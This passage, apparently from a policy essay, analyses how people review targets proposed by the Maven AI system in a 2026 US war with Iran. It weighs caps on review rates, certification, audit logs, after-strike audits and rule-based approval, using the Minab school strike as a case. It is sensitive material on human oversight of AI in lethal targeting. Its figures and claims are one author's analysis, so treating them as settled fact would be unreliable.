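O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told him that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. This is an informed outsider's judgement, and he did not say how long the window is.

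A cap on how many targets one reviewer may decide in an hour would protect that window. At 12 each, a cell of 20 could make at most 240 decisions an hour, about a quarter of the army's aim of a thousand. The cap would also help with the fear of penalties, because a reviewer who had reached the limit wouldn't have to explain to an impatient commander why the queue had stopped.

A cap on how many targets each reviewer decides does not guarantee careful review, because a reviewer with five minutes per target can still spend only 20 seconds on it. If the cap covers every decision, easy dismissals use it up, and if it covers only approvals, reviewers near the limit have a reason to reject good targets. A minimum review time for buildings in populated areas would avoid the worst of these problems. There is little direct evidence for either approach. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, volume targets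 discouraged proper review, which suggests that removing such pressure would help but does not show that a cap works.

Slower approval may matter less than commanders assume. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Admiral Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". When the list is finite, slower approval delays strikes but does not reduce their number. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A delay can still do serious harm on the first day of fighting, or when a launcher is about to fire.

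Certification determines who may approve targets and is meant to ensure that they are competent. Most Maven users never approve a target, so the Pentagon could start by certifying the few who do. Certifying every user would be hard because there are so many. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. A two-day course for the additional 50,000 would take 100,000 working days.

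Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. A certificate should use planted cases to test that skill rather than the ability to operate the software. It should also expire quickly, because Maven changed dozens of times in a few months, and an officer who qualified before those changes learned a somewhat different system. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging, though training may not explain them.

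### Logs and later audits

Maven could record how long each reviewer had a target open, which sources the reviewer looked at, and the reason for any rejection. This would take almost no time. The rejection rate alone doesn't show how carefully reviewers checked the targets, but a log showing that a reviewer spent 20 seconds on a building and opened no sources would be clear evidence of a cursory review.

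An audit re-examines a random sample of targets after the strikes. Checking 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at eight hours each would take ten people about six weeks. If 3 of the 300 were wrong, the best estimate for the whole campaign would be about 130 wrong targets, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 375. The auditors should also sample rejected targets, since otherwise nobody will find out when a reviewer was right to reject one. A record of correct rejections would give staff some protection against the charge of slowing things down.

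Lewis told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that no one challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can make the same error faster.

The aftermath of the Minab strike shows how an audit can fail. Nobody ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual third-stage review. A US official told Cohen that the strike needed an inquiry by a body independent of any agency that might have been involved. That is reasonable, because the agency maintains the database that was wrong. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time, with the agency's findings serving as evidence for the inquiry. Restricting the interviews to a handful of officers also deprived the people still choosing targets of an audit's main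 benefit.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing in the middle of a war would be hard for any commander, but the pause could apply only to the type of target involved, such as fixed sites with old files. Crootof proposes ways to compensate civilians for accidents in war, partly because compensation would give the institution a lasting reason to learn from its mistakes.

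Outsiders can do some auditing without the military's help. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced the software, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The software didn't necessarily cause the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Outsiders would need the military's own logs to separate these effects.

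### Putting human judgement into rules instead of single targets

There is a case for no longer approving each target. An approval that takes 3.6 or even 72 seconds may stop almost nothing, yet it takes up skilled people's time and leaves an officer to blame. Software now handles many of the steps before and after approval. After talking to Palantir representatives in May 2026, the defence publication Janes reported that parts of the company's platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system connects everything else from sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers gave that approval on a phone or tablet. When the other steps are that fast, commanders will push hardest to speed up approval, because it is the one slow step left.

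On this view, people should decide beforehand what forces may attack, where, when and at what risk to civilians. A rule might allow forces, for six hours, to attack missile launchers that two kinds of sensor have identified in a stretch of desert with no building within 500 metres. Lawyers and civilian harm staff could debate the rule for a week, which they can never do for a single launcher. They could also test it. In the 200 hours it takes to review 10,000 targets for 72 seconds each, staff could apply a draft rule to 200 past cases and study each for an hour. If the rule selected no wrong targets, its true error rate would probably be below 1.5 per cent, as long as future cases resembled past ones.

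Armed forces already work partly this way, through rules of engagement, no-strike lists and casualty thresholds. Gaza is the best evidence that such rules matter more than checking each target. In the example of the 100 bombed houses, a limit of five civilians per strike saved far more people than identifying every target correctly did.

Minab is the hardest case for the proposal. A rule that allowed attacks on Revolutionary Guard naval bases would have passed any legal review, and the school would still have been on the list. Rules are applied to targets as the records describe them, so a person or a system still has to check that the description is correct. A badly drafted rule can also affect every target it covers, not just one as a careless approval does. And people under pressure can loosen the rules, as reportedly happened with Lavender's threshold on days with too few targets.

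Planners who write a rule are arguably planning the attacks made under it, so the law would require them to do everything feasible to verify the targets. It is hard to see how they could meet that duty for a building nobody has looked at, when looking takes a few minutes. A rule also can't account for events the planners did not foresee, such as a crew climbing out of a launcher to surrender.

The proposal is therefore convincing for launchers in empty desert and ships in a closed area, where the description is easy to confirm and few civilians are nearby, but it is weak for buildings. Sensible rules would send every building in a populated area to a person for review, which is close to sorting targets by risk. A ten-second look may be enough to see that a supposed tank is a tractor, but whether anyone should still check the easy targets remains in dispute.

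### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the Pentagon in January 2026, about seven weeks before the war with Iran. According to the strategy, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment." This applies to AI in general and doesn't address who approves a target, but a headquarters that follows it will find it hard to justify slowing approvals with a cap, a block or a second reader.

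The same strategy could help reviewers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Hegseth, in his memorandum of 9 January, authorized and directed the Pentagon's chief AI office to break down barriers to data. The office could use that authority to link the official target database to the tools analysts use to record what they see. Such a link would have brought the 2019 note about the school to the people who needed it.

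Outside rules are unlikely to push the other way. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judged the Biden administration's rules on military AI risk inadequate and warned that they might weaken further under Trump. The known changes since Minab fit the strategy's priorities. Central Command has improved its flags and added more open-source data, which makes review better without slowing it much. The tighter refresh procedures may slow it somewhat, but there is no public sign of a cap on approvals or of a reader who works without seeing the software's label.
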